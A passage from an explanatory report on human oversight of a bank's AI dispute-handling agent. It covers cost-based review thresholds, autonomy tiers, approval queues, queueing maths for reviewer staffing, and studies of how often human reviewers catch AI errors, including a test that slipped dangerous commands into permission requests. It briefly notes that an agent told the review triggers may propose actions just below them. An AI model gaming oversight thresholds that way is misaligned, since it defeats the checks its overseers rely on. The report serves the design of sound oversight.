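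A customer's request for a person can reveal errors that the bank's data doesn't show. For example, the customer may know that she cancelled her hotel booking by phone, even though the hotel has no record of it. But the customers who most need help may be the least likely to ask, and some won't realise that software made the decision. Fraudsters may also ask for a person if they expect people to be easier to persuade.

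A customer may soon have her own AI agent file the dispute. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said in November 2026 that a financial institution cannot tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authority or is keeping to her instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. MAS plans to help develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol that would let a bank learn whom an agent represents and what it may do, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. Until a bank has such a check, it could reasonably send a claim to a person simply because it came from an unidentified agent.

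### What a review is worth

The bank still has to decide where to set a limit. Bryan Keasberry of the compliance software company Fenergo says in The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* that getting a bank's departments to agree on issues such as the level of human review is harder than building the technology. A simple calculation can at least give the departments figures to discuss.

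Let p be the chance that a proposed refund is wrong, and L the loss if the bank pays it anyway. If nobody reads the refund, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer catches a share d of the wrong refunds, which reduces the expected loss to p × (1 − d) × L. But each review costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and the effects of making the customer wait. The review is worth its cost if the loss it prevents is larger than c:

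p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones, and a review costs £6. For simplicity, suppose also that the bank loses the whole amount of a wrong refund. Then L has to exceed £6 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about £430. The bank should send larger refunds to a person and release smaller ones. A review of the £84 hotel refund would cost £6 and prevent an expected loss of £1.18.

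The limit depends heavily on p, and p varies a great deal from one refund to another. With the same catch rate and cost, the break-even amounts are:

| Chance that the refund is wrong | Review refunds above |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | £1,714 |
| 2% | £429 |
| 5% | £171 |
| 10% | £86 |
| 30% | £29 |

A single limit for every customer therefore wastes reviewers' time. If a third dispute in a month raises the chance of error to 15%, even the £84 refund is worth reviewing, because the expected saving is £8.82. A £1,000 refund to a customer with a long clean record may not be worth reviewing. In this calculation, the other triggers are mainly useful as evidence about p.

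The catch rate matters just as much. If reviewers catch only 35% of wrong refunds instead of 70%, the limit at a 2% error rate doubles to about £860. The 70% figure needs to be tested against evidence, and the catch rate will also differ by type of error. A reviewer may be good at spotting a forged receipt but poor at spotting an error that also appears in the card record.

So far the calculation assumes that reviewers never reject a correct refund. If they do so with probability f, and each such mistake costs G, the condition becomes:

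p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

If reviewers wrongly reject 3% of correct refunds, and each mistake costs the bank £40 in complaints and repeated work, each review costs about £1.18 more. This raises the limit modestly, to roughly £510.

If refusing a refund that the bank owes does as much harm as paying one that it doesn't, so that G equals L, the limit rises to about £1,430 at a false rejection rate of 1%. When that rate is above about 1.4%, review does more harm than good for refunds of any size. Correct refunds outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of mistaken rejections can cancel out the benefit of catching errors. The bank may not notice, because its accounts show a wrongly refused refund as money saved. The customer bears the loss unless she complains. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether to count her loss, and I see no good argument for a regulated bank to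 leave it out.

The calculation also needs an estimate of p, which the bank can only get by having people read refunds. If reviewers see nothing below £430, nobody will learn when small refunds start to go wrong. The bank should have a person read a random sample of refunds after release, which is a natural use for SAFR's "observe" outcome. To estimate an error rate near 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, it would need a sample of about 750 refunds. At ten an hour, reading them would take about 75 hours.

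The formula also assumes that every refund is a separate event. But a reviewer who corrects one partial claim and recognises the software fault behind it could prevent hundreds of overpayments, which would make that review worth far more than the formula's estimate. The formula treats c as constant too, but customers wait longer as the queue grows, so c rises with each extra case.

### From Chow's rule to deferral

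This reasoning goes back at least to the 1950s, when C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could guess at a smudged letter or reject it, leaving it to a person. In a 1957 paper on character recognition and in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that the machine should accept its best guess only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold, which depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. If a correct answer has no penalty, an error has a penalty of L and a rejection has a penalty of c, the machine should reject the letter whenever the chance of error is above c ÷ L.

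That is the bank's rule with a perfect reviewer, where d is 100%. For the £84 refund, c ÷ L is about 7%. With reviewers who catch only 70% of errors, the figure rises to about 10%. Chow proved that no other rule gives fewer errors for the same share of rejections. The proof assumes that the machine uses the true probabilities, so it doesn't cover an overconfident agent.

Later research dropped the assumption that the person is always right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained models to account for the accuracy and biases of the person who would receive the case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train the model and the deferral rule together, and proved that it approaches the best possible rule as data accumulate. Under this approach, a case goes to a person when the person is more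 likely than the model to get it right, by enough to justify asking. If an agent is unsure about a currency conversion but a tired reviewer would get it wrong more often, deferring makes an error more likely.

Real review teams also have limited time and members of varying skill. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves and colleagues (2024) tested a method that assigns fraud cases among nine simulated analysts, each with a limited capacity. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives they tried. To use the method, a bank would need to know how each of its reviewers performs on each kind of case. Banks rarely have those data, because usually only one person decides each case and nobody checks the decision. For a team of five, it seems better to start with a few well-chosen triggers and a regular random sample.

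### Where a money rule is inadequate

The cost rule works fairly well for refunds because most of the harm is financial and the bank can repair it. It works badly when the harm is to someone's health or legal rights, or when the harm depends on how the bank treats different groups of people.

A rule that sends the largest refund claims to a person gives more human attention to customers who spend more, although losing £60 may hurt a poor customer more than losing £600 hurts a rich one. A trigger based on payment size also misses refusals, because they involve no payment. The bank could instead treat approvals and refusals differently, letting the agent approve small claims by itself but requiring a person to confirm any refusal that accuses the customer of dishonesty. California has made a similar distinction in health insurance since 2025, barring software from denying care as medically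 unnecessary without a decision by a qualified clinician.

Discrimination is hard to catch by reviewing cases one at a time. Suppose the triggers hold 4% of refunds for most customers but 12% for recent immigrants, whose short records the software flags as unusual. Each hold may seem reasonable to its reviewer, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the groups. More review can even widen a gap. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that letting a model decline its least confident cases could raise its average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups. The bank needs to compare the rates of holds, refusals and errors across groups, and to change any trigger that produces a gap it cannot justify. This requires data about customers' backgrounds, which the bank may lack or be reluctant to collect.

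The cost rule is a poor fit for patient safety, partly because it puts a price on L and partly because it relies on averages. A hospital could assign a money value to a fatal overdose and conclude that, at a low enough error rate, no clinician needs to read the agent's drug orders. Few patients would accept that reasoning, and a very small p would be estimated from very few observed errors. A better approach is to sort actions by the worst harm they could plausibly do. A clinician decides every order that could kill or permanently injure, however confident the agent is, and the cost rule applies only to the rest. Software should also enforce fixed dose limits, because clinicians miss errors too. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, has described a similar principle, under which medical diagnoses face higher validation standards than logistics, according to Computer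 Weekly's *Singapore unveils efforts to govern agentic AI, prepare for post-quantum era*.

A pharmacist who spends the day approving routine orders has less time for other patients and may stop reading the orders carefully, so the mandatory review list should be short. When the hospital is short of staff, it should stop the agent from taking dangerous actions rather than let the agent take them without review.

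### Autonomy tiers

Firms can combine these decisions by sorting an agent's possible actions into tiers, according to how much it may do without asking. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends something close to this in its framework for agents of January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* reports that it advises organisations to define limits on an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, along with checkpoints at which a person must approve. For the dispute agent, four tiers would match SAFR's four outcomes:

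| Tier | What the agent may do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | Nothing; it has no permission | Refund a different card; delete a dispute record |
| Approval | Propose, and wait for a person | Refund more than £430; refuse a claim as dishonest |
| Observed | Act, with a person checking some cases later | Make small refunds in the weeks after an update |
| Independent | Act within fixed limits | Refund £84 to a customer with a clean record |

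A tier is set in advance for a whole class of actions, while a trigger depends on the particular case. The safest way to combine them is to let triggers make the treatment of an action stricter but never looser. For example, a third dispute in a month can send an £84 refund to a reviewer, but a £900 refund still needs review however confident the agent is.

For actions in the top row, the bank should remove the agent's permission rather than just instruct it not to act, because an instruction can fail if the agent misreads it or an attacker overrides it. Charltons Quantum also distinguishes actions that are "structurally unavailable" from those that are only prohibited.

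The amount of evidence a bank needs before moving a class of actions to a freer tier depends on the error rate it will tolerate. If people check 300 randomly chosen refunds and find no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they must check about 3,000 and find none. These figures hold only if the checkers would have recognised an error, and they apply only to the version of the agent they checked.

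## How a review queue works and how many people it needs

Once a trigger has flagged a refund for human review, the bank's software must hold the payment, find someone able to judge the case, and carry out that person's decision exactly. This is fairly ordinary engineering. Choosing the size of the team is harder, because five reviewers who cope easily with 60 cases an hour can fall badly behind at 72.

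### The life of a held refund

Suppose the customer who wants £84 back from the hotel has already disputed two other charges this month. That matches an escalation trigger, so the checking program withholds the payment.

The program first has to save the case somewhere that survives a restart. If the details were only in the agent's working memory, a crash or routine update could erase the refund or leave no record of whether it had gone out. Pan and Hou's *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent system for companies with chains of branches. When an action needs human confirmation, the software saves the whole task to a record marked as pending approval, and after a restart it rebuilds the task from that record alone. Their evidence is an account of their own product, but workflow software has long used this design.

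While a case awaits review, the agent should work on other disputes. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes one way to do this. The workflow issues a token, a unique code for that pause, and stops. A separate approval application shows the case to a reviewer and sends the token back with the decision, and the workflow then resumes. Reviewers work only through the application, which holds the credentials, so they cannot release a payment without leaving a record. An agent that just waits for the decision can be cut off. AWS warns that on one of its hosting services, a session that stops responding to health checks ends after 15 minutes.

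The case then needs a suitable reviewer. Anyone on the team can probably handle the £84 refund, but a claim involving suspected identity theft should go to someone trained in fraud, and a £5,000 refund to someone with authority to approve that much. Reviewing the oldest case first is fair and simple, although a case close to a card scheme's deadline should jump ahead. If urgent cases always go first, routine ones may never reach the front on a busy day, so a case's priority should rise as it ages.

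A reviewer who sees only "Approve hotel refund?" can do little more than guess. According to AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a review request should contain a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions so far. At the bank, the screen should state that approval will pay £84.00 to the card used for the original payment, close the dispute and start reclaiming the money from the hotel. It should also link to the customer's claim and the hotel's reply, since the agent's summary of them may be wrong. Pan and Hou's system can do a dry run of an action and give an automated critic the actual result before the action is carried out. Human reviewers could use the same preview.

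The reviewer can approve the refund, change it or refuse it. A changed refund needs checking again, because a reviewer who means to type £84 may type £840, which is more than the hotel charged. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, sends any action that a person has edited back through the automatic checks before it can take effect. After a refusal, it returns the task to the agent, which plans again. The agent might then propose the same refund with a more persuasive explanation and get a different reviewer, so the bank should keep the refusal attached to the claim and send any later proposal on that claim to a person.

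Reviewers also need to be able to act on more than a single case. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow or force a return to manual work.

After approval, the software must pay the refund exactly once. If the connection drops before the payment is confirmed, sending it again may pay the customer twice, while giving up may leave her unpaid. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code attached to the payment. If the same code arrives again, the receiving system does not make a second payment. Pan and Hou build this check into the single gateway through which all their agents act. The queue should also lock a case while one reviewer has it open, so that two people cannot decide it differently.

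Finally, the software records what happened. AWS lists the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation under review, the decision and any escalation. Approvals often end up in a different log from the agent's actions, which slows investigations. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) therefore recommends a single trace that links each request, model call, tool call and approval. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) reports that the banking software company Zafin does much of this for agents that write its code. An item that needs an answer waits in a state called "awaiting-human", and the system timestamps each decision at its review gates. The bank also needs these times to work out how many reviewers it requires.

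### Tying an approval to one action

When a reviewer approves a payment, the software must ensure that the approval applies only to that payment. If the record shows only that someone approved the case, the approval will also apply to any later changes to the case. The agent might reread the hotel's reply and raise the amount to £184, or an attacker might change the destination card.

A common safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from the refund's amount, card, customer and dispute number. The software stores this code with the approval and computes it again just before payment. If any of these details has changed, even by one digit, the codes differ and the refund goes back to the queue.

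The facts behind a payment can also change while its details stay the same. The hotel might refund the customer directly an hour after a reviewer approved the bank's payment, and she would then get her £84 twice. Reid and colleagues advise checking authority at the moment of each privileged action, especially after handoffs, delays, retries or changes of context. Their advice is for agents that pass work to one another, but it also fits a held refund, which has been delayed and perhaps retried. The approval should therefore expire, and the software should look up the latest state of the dispute before it pays. Fifteen minutes seems ample for a refund, since a working system would pay within seconds of approval. If the refund is still unpaid after that, something has probably broken.

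Reviewers who see the same harmless case forty times will want to approve all future cases at once. AWS accepts such standing approvals for routine operations if each covers a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and if the firm can audit and revoke it. Riskier operations should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. For example, after a parking company admits charging customers twice, the bank might approve all refunds of the duplicate charge up to £20 until Friday. A standing approval for all "parking refunds" would be too broad, because nobody would review any of them. Either approval is in effect a new rule, so the reviewer should need the same authority as whoever sets the escalation triggers.

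### When nobody answers

The review of a held action also needs a time limit. In Besanson's worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system denies it if nobody answers. Approving unanswered requests by default would be worse than having no queue, because human control would disappear whenever reviewers were busiest. A fraudster could cause this by flooding the bank with claims and waiting for the limit to pass.

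Before the final default, AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer, escalating to management, or falling back to a safe action, which typically means blocking the operation. Blocking works well for a purchase order that the company can submit again the next day. Refunds need more care, since a customer who is owed £84 should not lose her claim because five reviewers were busy. When the time limit passes, the bank can let the agent's proposal lapse without moving any money, but keep the claim open. The claim would go to a senior reviewer and then to the ordinary disputes staff, and the bank would tell the customer about the delay. All of this has to finish before the card scheme's deadline for reclaiming money from the hotel.

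For some actions, blocking is the dangerous default. If the agent proposes to freeze a stolen card, every minute of waiting gives the thief more time to use it, while an unnecessary freeze is easy to lift. The bank should let the freeze take effect at once and have someone review it afterwards. The right default is the one that does less harm if nobody reviews the action, and the bank has to choose it for each kind of action before it switches the agent on.

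### How long cases wait

How often the time limit passes depends mostly on staffing. The mathematics comes from queueing theory, which grew out of the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. It needs four quantities:

- The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of cases that enter the queue per hour. At the bank it is 60.
- The service rate, μ, is the number one reviewer can decide per hour when there is always a case to work on. At four minutes each, it is 15.
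- The number of reviewers, n, is 5.
- Utilisation, ρ, is the share of the team's time that the cases take up: ρ = λ ÷ (n × μ) = 60 ÷ 75, or 80%.

Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the length of a queue to the wait:

N = λ × W

N is the average number of cases waiting and W is the average wait. If 20 cases are waiting on average and 60 arrive each hour, the average wait is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and reviews, provided the queue doesn't keep growing. But a manager can't use it to calculate what the wait would be with one more reviewer.

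For that, planners use the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability P that a new case finds every reviewer busy. Let a = λ ÷ μ, which is the number of reviewers the work would occupy if it arrived perfectly evenly. Then:

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!

B = (aⁿ/n!) ÷ (1 − ρ)

P = B ÷ (S + B)

Average wait = P ÷ (n × μ − λ)

S covers situations when at least one reviewer is free, and B covers those when all of them are busy. At the bank, a is 4, S is 34.33 and B is 42.67, so P is 42.67 ÷ 77, or about 55%. The team can decide 15 more cases an hour than arrive, so a case waits an average of 0.55 ÷ 15 hours, or about 2.2 minutes, before a reviewer opens it. The review adds another four minutes.

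The same formula gives these results for other arrival rates with five reviewers:

| Cases an hour | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60% | 24% | 0.5 minutes | 0.4 |
| 60 | 80% | 55% | 2.2 minutes | 2.2 |
| 66 | 88% | 72% | 4.8 minutes | 5.3 |
| 70 | 93% | 84% | 10 minutes | 12 |
| 72 | 96% | 90% | 18 minutes | 22 |
| 74 | 99% | 97% | 58 minutes | 72 |
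| 75 or more | 100% or more | – | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 60 cases an hour to 72 adds a fifth to the work and makes the wait eight times longer. *Queue &amp; AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a theoretical study of teams that check AI output, explains this steep rise with a formula that treats the team as a single server. The wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation. This ratio is 4 at 80% utilisation (60 cases an hour) and 24 at 96% (72 cases an hour). At exactly 75 cases an hour, the bank's reviewers could in principle keep up, but they can never recover the minutes they lose when the queue runs empty, so the backlog still grows over time.

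Besanson uses the same queueing model to test whether oversight is real. The test compares the average wait with the action's "reversibility window", the time within which someone could undo the action without growing cost. If the average wait is longer, human review is too slow to count. This is a sensible minimum, but an average can pass the test while many individual cases fail it. The chance that a case is still waiting after a time t is:

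P × e^(−(n × μ − λ) × t)

At 60 cases an hour, the bank's average wait is only 2.2 minutes, but about 4.5% of cases, or 27 a day, would pass a ten-minute limit unopened. At 72 an hour, the formula gives about 55%, which is too high because it ignores the relief from lapsed cases leaving the queue. A firm should set its time limits by the slowest few per cent of cases.

An 18-minute wait is harmless for most customers, because the refund will take days to reach their accounts anyway. The bigger problem at 96% utilisation is slow recovery from a backlog. If 45 extra cases pile up during a computer failure, a team receiving 60 cases an hour clears them in three hours. A team receiving 72 an hour needs 15 hours, which is longer than its working day.

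### Where the formula breaks down

The formula relies on assumptions that each fail somewhat in a real bank. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (most reviews are short and a few are very long), and that all reviewers work equally fast, share one queue, and never go off shift.

Arrivals are the worst offender, because disputes come in bursts. Bartolucci and Vivo handle moderate irregularity with an approximation by the mathematician John Kingman, which multiplies the wait by a measure of variability:

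(variability of arrivals + variability of review times) ÷ 2

Here variability means the variance divided by the square of the mean. Both terms equal 1 under Erlang's assumptions, so the factor is 1. If burstiness raises the first term to 4, the factor becomes 2.5. At the bank, this would raise the 2.2-minute wait to roughly 5.5 minutes and the 18-minute wait to roughly 45.

A large burst with a single cause needs a different calculation. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting how much AI output enters human review, tracks the backlog in units of review time:

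Next backlog = backlog + new work − capacity (or zero, if that is negative)

Suppose an airline collapses at noon and held cases double to 120 for one hour. Those cases need 480 minutes of review, but the team has only 300 minutes available, so 180 minutes of work, or 45 cases, are left over. The last customers of that hour wait about 36 minutes. Once arrivals return to normal, the team has 60 spare minutes an hour, so the backlog takes three hours to clear. The average over the whole day is only 66 cases an hour, for which Erlang's formula gives a wait of 4.8 minutes, so a manager who planned from daily averages would not have expected the backlog. The bank should plan for its busiest hours, using records broken down by quarter of an hour if possible.

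The assumption of one shared queue greatly affects the wait. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another queueing model of work that AI passes to people, also pools its experts. If the bank instead assigned 12 cases an hour to each reviewer's own list, the average wait would rise from 2.2 minutes to 16, because one reviewer could sit idle while a colleague had six cases waiting. Specialist queues have the same drawback, so it is usually better to train most reviewers for most kinds of dispute and reserve specialists for the few cases that need them.

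When one of the five reviewers goes to lunch, capacity falls to 60 cases an hour, the same as the arrival rate, and the queue starts to grow. The bank therefore needs five people reviewing throughout the day. Over ten hours a day, five days a week, that takes 250 hours of work a week. If each employee works a 35-hour week and loses 30% of it to leave, sickness, training and breaks, the bank needs ten or eleven employees.

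In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an error that a reviewer misses can return later to the same team as a complaint or a correction. Suppose one in ten held refunds is wrong, reviewers miss 30% of those, and each miss later takes 20 minutes to fix. That adds an average of 0.6 minutes to every case, which raises utilisation from 80% to 92% and the average wait from 2.2 minutes to about 9. A bank that measures only the four minutes spent on the first review will hire too few people.

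### Responses to overload

Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation define in advance the largest load a reviewer can sustain for each risk level and time period. They give no figure, which is reasonable because the limit depends on the work. The example bank might choose 13 cases an hour per reviewer, or 65 for the team, which leaves some room for an uneven workload. *Flow-by-Flow* caps total review time instead of the number of cases. That seems better where cases differ a lot, because ten identity-theft claims can take longer than forty duplicate parking charges.

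Reid and colleagues recommend tracking several measures to show when the limit is near: the age of cases in the queue, approvals per hour, the time a reviewer spends on each case, how often reviewers escalate or override, and how many seeded errors (known wrong cases placed in the queue) they catch. AWS adds the number of cases waiting. These measures need to be read together, because approvals per hour can rise when reviewers are rushing as well as when they are working more efficiently. The age of the oldest waiting case gives an earlier warning than the average wait of completed cases, because that average leaves out cases still waiting.

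Suppose held cases at the bank rise to 90 an hour, or 7.5% of all proposals, but the team can decide only 75 an hour. Managers should first ask why the number rose, because a surge may be the first visible sign of a fault in the agent. Whatever the cause, they can respond in several ways.

Slowing the agent is the quickest option and the easiest to reverse. To bring the queue back to 60 cases an hour, the bank would have to cut the agent from 1,200 proposals an hour to 800. This would delay 400 refunds an hour, 370 of which would never have needed a reviewer, so the bank would be making many honest customers wait in order to protect a few. It can delay fewer customers by slowing only the kind of dispute that causes the surge. A slower agent also does less damage if it turns out to be faulty, which is a good reason to try this first.

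The bank could also pause less urgent work that uses the same reviewers. If the reviewers also check the agent's proposals to waive overdraft fees, those can wait until the evening, but the evening shift will then have to review them on top of its own work. The delay may also matter more to the customer than to the bank, since a £30 fee can matter a great deal to someone with an empty account.

Adding reviewers maintains both speed and checking but costs more money. A sixth reviewer would bring capacity to exactly 90 cases an hour, which is not enough, while a seventh would cut the average wait to about 2.5 minutes. But few banks can find two competent reviewers in an hour. Staff borrowed from another department will be slower and miss things, so the formula overstates their help unless the bank has trained them beforehand and lets them practise regularly.

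Raising the escalation threshold is probably the most tempting response because it shortens the queue without hiring anyone or delaying any customer, but it means that fewer cases are checked. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) builds the idea into software. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers and keeps the share of sets that miss the true answer below a chosen limit. Unless the set contains exactly one answer, the case goes to a person. If reviewers run short, the software raises the limit, which shrinks the sets and sends fewer cases to people. The statistical guarantee then holds only at the weaker level. If the bank had promised that no more than 2% of its automatic answers would be wrong, it might now be promising 4%.

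Reid and colleagues do not list this option. They say that when load exceeds capacity, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The disagreement is partly about which cases are at stake. If the bank holds a refund purely because of the cost rule, a modest rise in the threshold makes sense, because a refund just above the limit was barely worth reviewing. If a case is in the queue because of a legal duty or a risk of serious harm, Besanson's default of denial is much safer. If the surge comes from a fault in the agent, a higher threshold would release the refunds that the triggers had caught.

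If managers don't raise the official threshold when the queue is congested, reviewers may raise it themselves in practice. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who tries to minimise total costs responds to congestion by letting more low-risk and medium-risk items through unchecked and spending less time on the risky ones. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, but the pressure it describes is plausible. If the threshold has to rise, it is better for a named manager to raise it by a limited amount for a limited time, and log the change, than for tired reviewers to each raise it unofficially.

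Besanson suggests a remedy that is cheaper than hiring: giving the agent a summary of the rules so that it proposes fewer actions that need review. Besanson argues that halving the arrivals this way can help a saturated queue more than hiring can. It would help if the agent currently sends incomplete claims to reviewers when it could ask the customer for the missing receipt. But an agent that has the review triggers in its instructions may also make proposals that fall just below them, so the bank would still need its running totals of related refunds.

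None of these responses will work permanently if the agent's workload keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* shows formally that when review capacity is fixed and demand keeps growing, the backlog can stay stable only if the share of work that people see falls towards zero. Five reviewers can read at most 6.25% of 1,200 proposals an hour. If the bank doubles the agent's work to 2,400, they can read at most about 3.1%, whatever share its policy requires. A bank that gives the agent more work without adding reviewers has therefore reduced its oversight, and should have to justify that as it would loosening any other control.

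### What review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide that quotes prices from July 2026, estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an agent doing a customer-service task in banking. Charges for the AI model itself are frequently only 20 to 25%. These percentages exclude fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. The guide describes a typical kind of agent, though other publications may present the estimate as a measurement of one bank's agent. It gives no method or sample, so the figures are best taken as a consultancy's rough estimate.

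It is plausible, though, even for a bank that reviews only one refund in twenty. If each reviewer costs £30 an hour including overheads, the five cost £150 an hour, or £2.50 for each held refund. Spread over all 1,200 proposals, that is 12.5p each. If the model costs 4p per proposal, oversight makes up about 76% of the total, and halving the model's price would save only 2p per proposal. More review would raise that share. McKinsey expects risk staff and other experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when banks onboard new customers. At that rate, the example bank would review 120 to 240 cases an hour and, at the same utilisation, need ten to twenty reviewers.

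McKinsey advises firms to cut these costs by redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. Some of these changes have no downside. If better software fetches the hotel's reply automatically and a review takes three minutes instead of four, the same five people can decide 100 cases an hour. But a firm can also report the same saving by holding fewer cases or hurrying the reviewers, and its accounts won't show how it made the saving.

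Spare capacity also looks like waste in those accounts. At 60 cases an hour, the five reviewers are idle for a fifth of their time. A sixth reviewer would cost another £30 an hour and cut the average wait from 2.2 minutes to about 0.6, which hardly any customer would notice. At 72 cases an hour, the same £30 cuts the wait from 18 minutes to 1.7 and saves customers almost 20 hours of waiting between them every hour. *Operating Imperfect AI* models this by charging for delay at a rate that rises faster and faster as the queue lengthens. The bank cannot know in advance how busy a day will be, so it seems sensible to pay for a sixth person who does other useful work and can start reviewing within minutes.

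If one held refund in ten is wrong and the reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones, the bank pays roughly £36 for each error caught. Halving the catch rate would double that cost.

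## Whether reviewers catch the errors

The calculations for the bank assume that reviewers catch 70% of the wrong refunds they see, but that figure is a guess. The closest evidence comes from radiologists, other doctors, officials and people who supervise AI agents. Most of it suggests a lower catch rate, though the rate varies greatly with the task and what the reviewer can see.

### Professionals who receive machine advice

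*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identifies a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experiment on automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, each with a suggested rating beside it. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results may differ from a hospital's performance with a tool it knows well.

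Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. The sample is tiny, but the result may differ from the mammography result because a mark on a scan directs an expert to a spot she can inspect, while a suggested rating gives her nothing specific to check.

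Officials don't seem to trust algorithms more than human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, told some people that a prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In three experiments, the last with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. This doesn't show that officials would catch a wrong prediction, since people can defer too much to both.

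Results were more encouraging at a child-protection hotline in the United States, where a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they did not depend on the score.

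*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as a reviewer does. Combining the two tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. Similarly, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that a reader and an AI tool will catch each other's errors. This suggests that the bank's review is most useful for refunds about which its staff know something the agent doesn't.

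### People who approve an agent's actions

The largest test of people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its product Claude Code is an agent that writes software and, in manual mode, asks the user's permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. For the test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the command shown in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A second AI model that checked the same commands automatically blocked 937 of them (89%).

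Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, and they may have been less careful than a bank's staff would be. Still, the gap is so large that a fairer test would probably also find one.

People did considerably better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of these. But they may have been glad of some of the ones they allowed, so the 60% partly measures what people were willing to accept. Thirty of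 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

The third experiment involved errors that are harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faulty code passed the automatic checks on screen, and the instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults that passed the checks (39%), with rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five, so a bank would learn little by asking its reviewers how sure they are.

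None of these people were settling card disputes, but their results give a range of catch rates to try in the bank's figures. The table uses the same assumptions as before: a review costs £6, 2% of refunds are wrong when the bank sets its limit, and one in ten of the 600 refunds held each day is wrong.

| Catch rate | Review refunds above | Wrong refunds approved each day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (assumed so far) | £429 | 18 |
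| 60% (Yan) | £500 | 24 |
| 39% (Dissanayake and colleagues) | £769 | 37 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic) | £2,206 | 52 |

At the lowest rate, the bank would be paying five people to stop eight wrong refunds a day.

### What an override rate means

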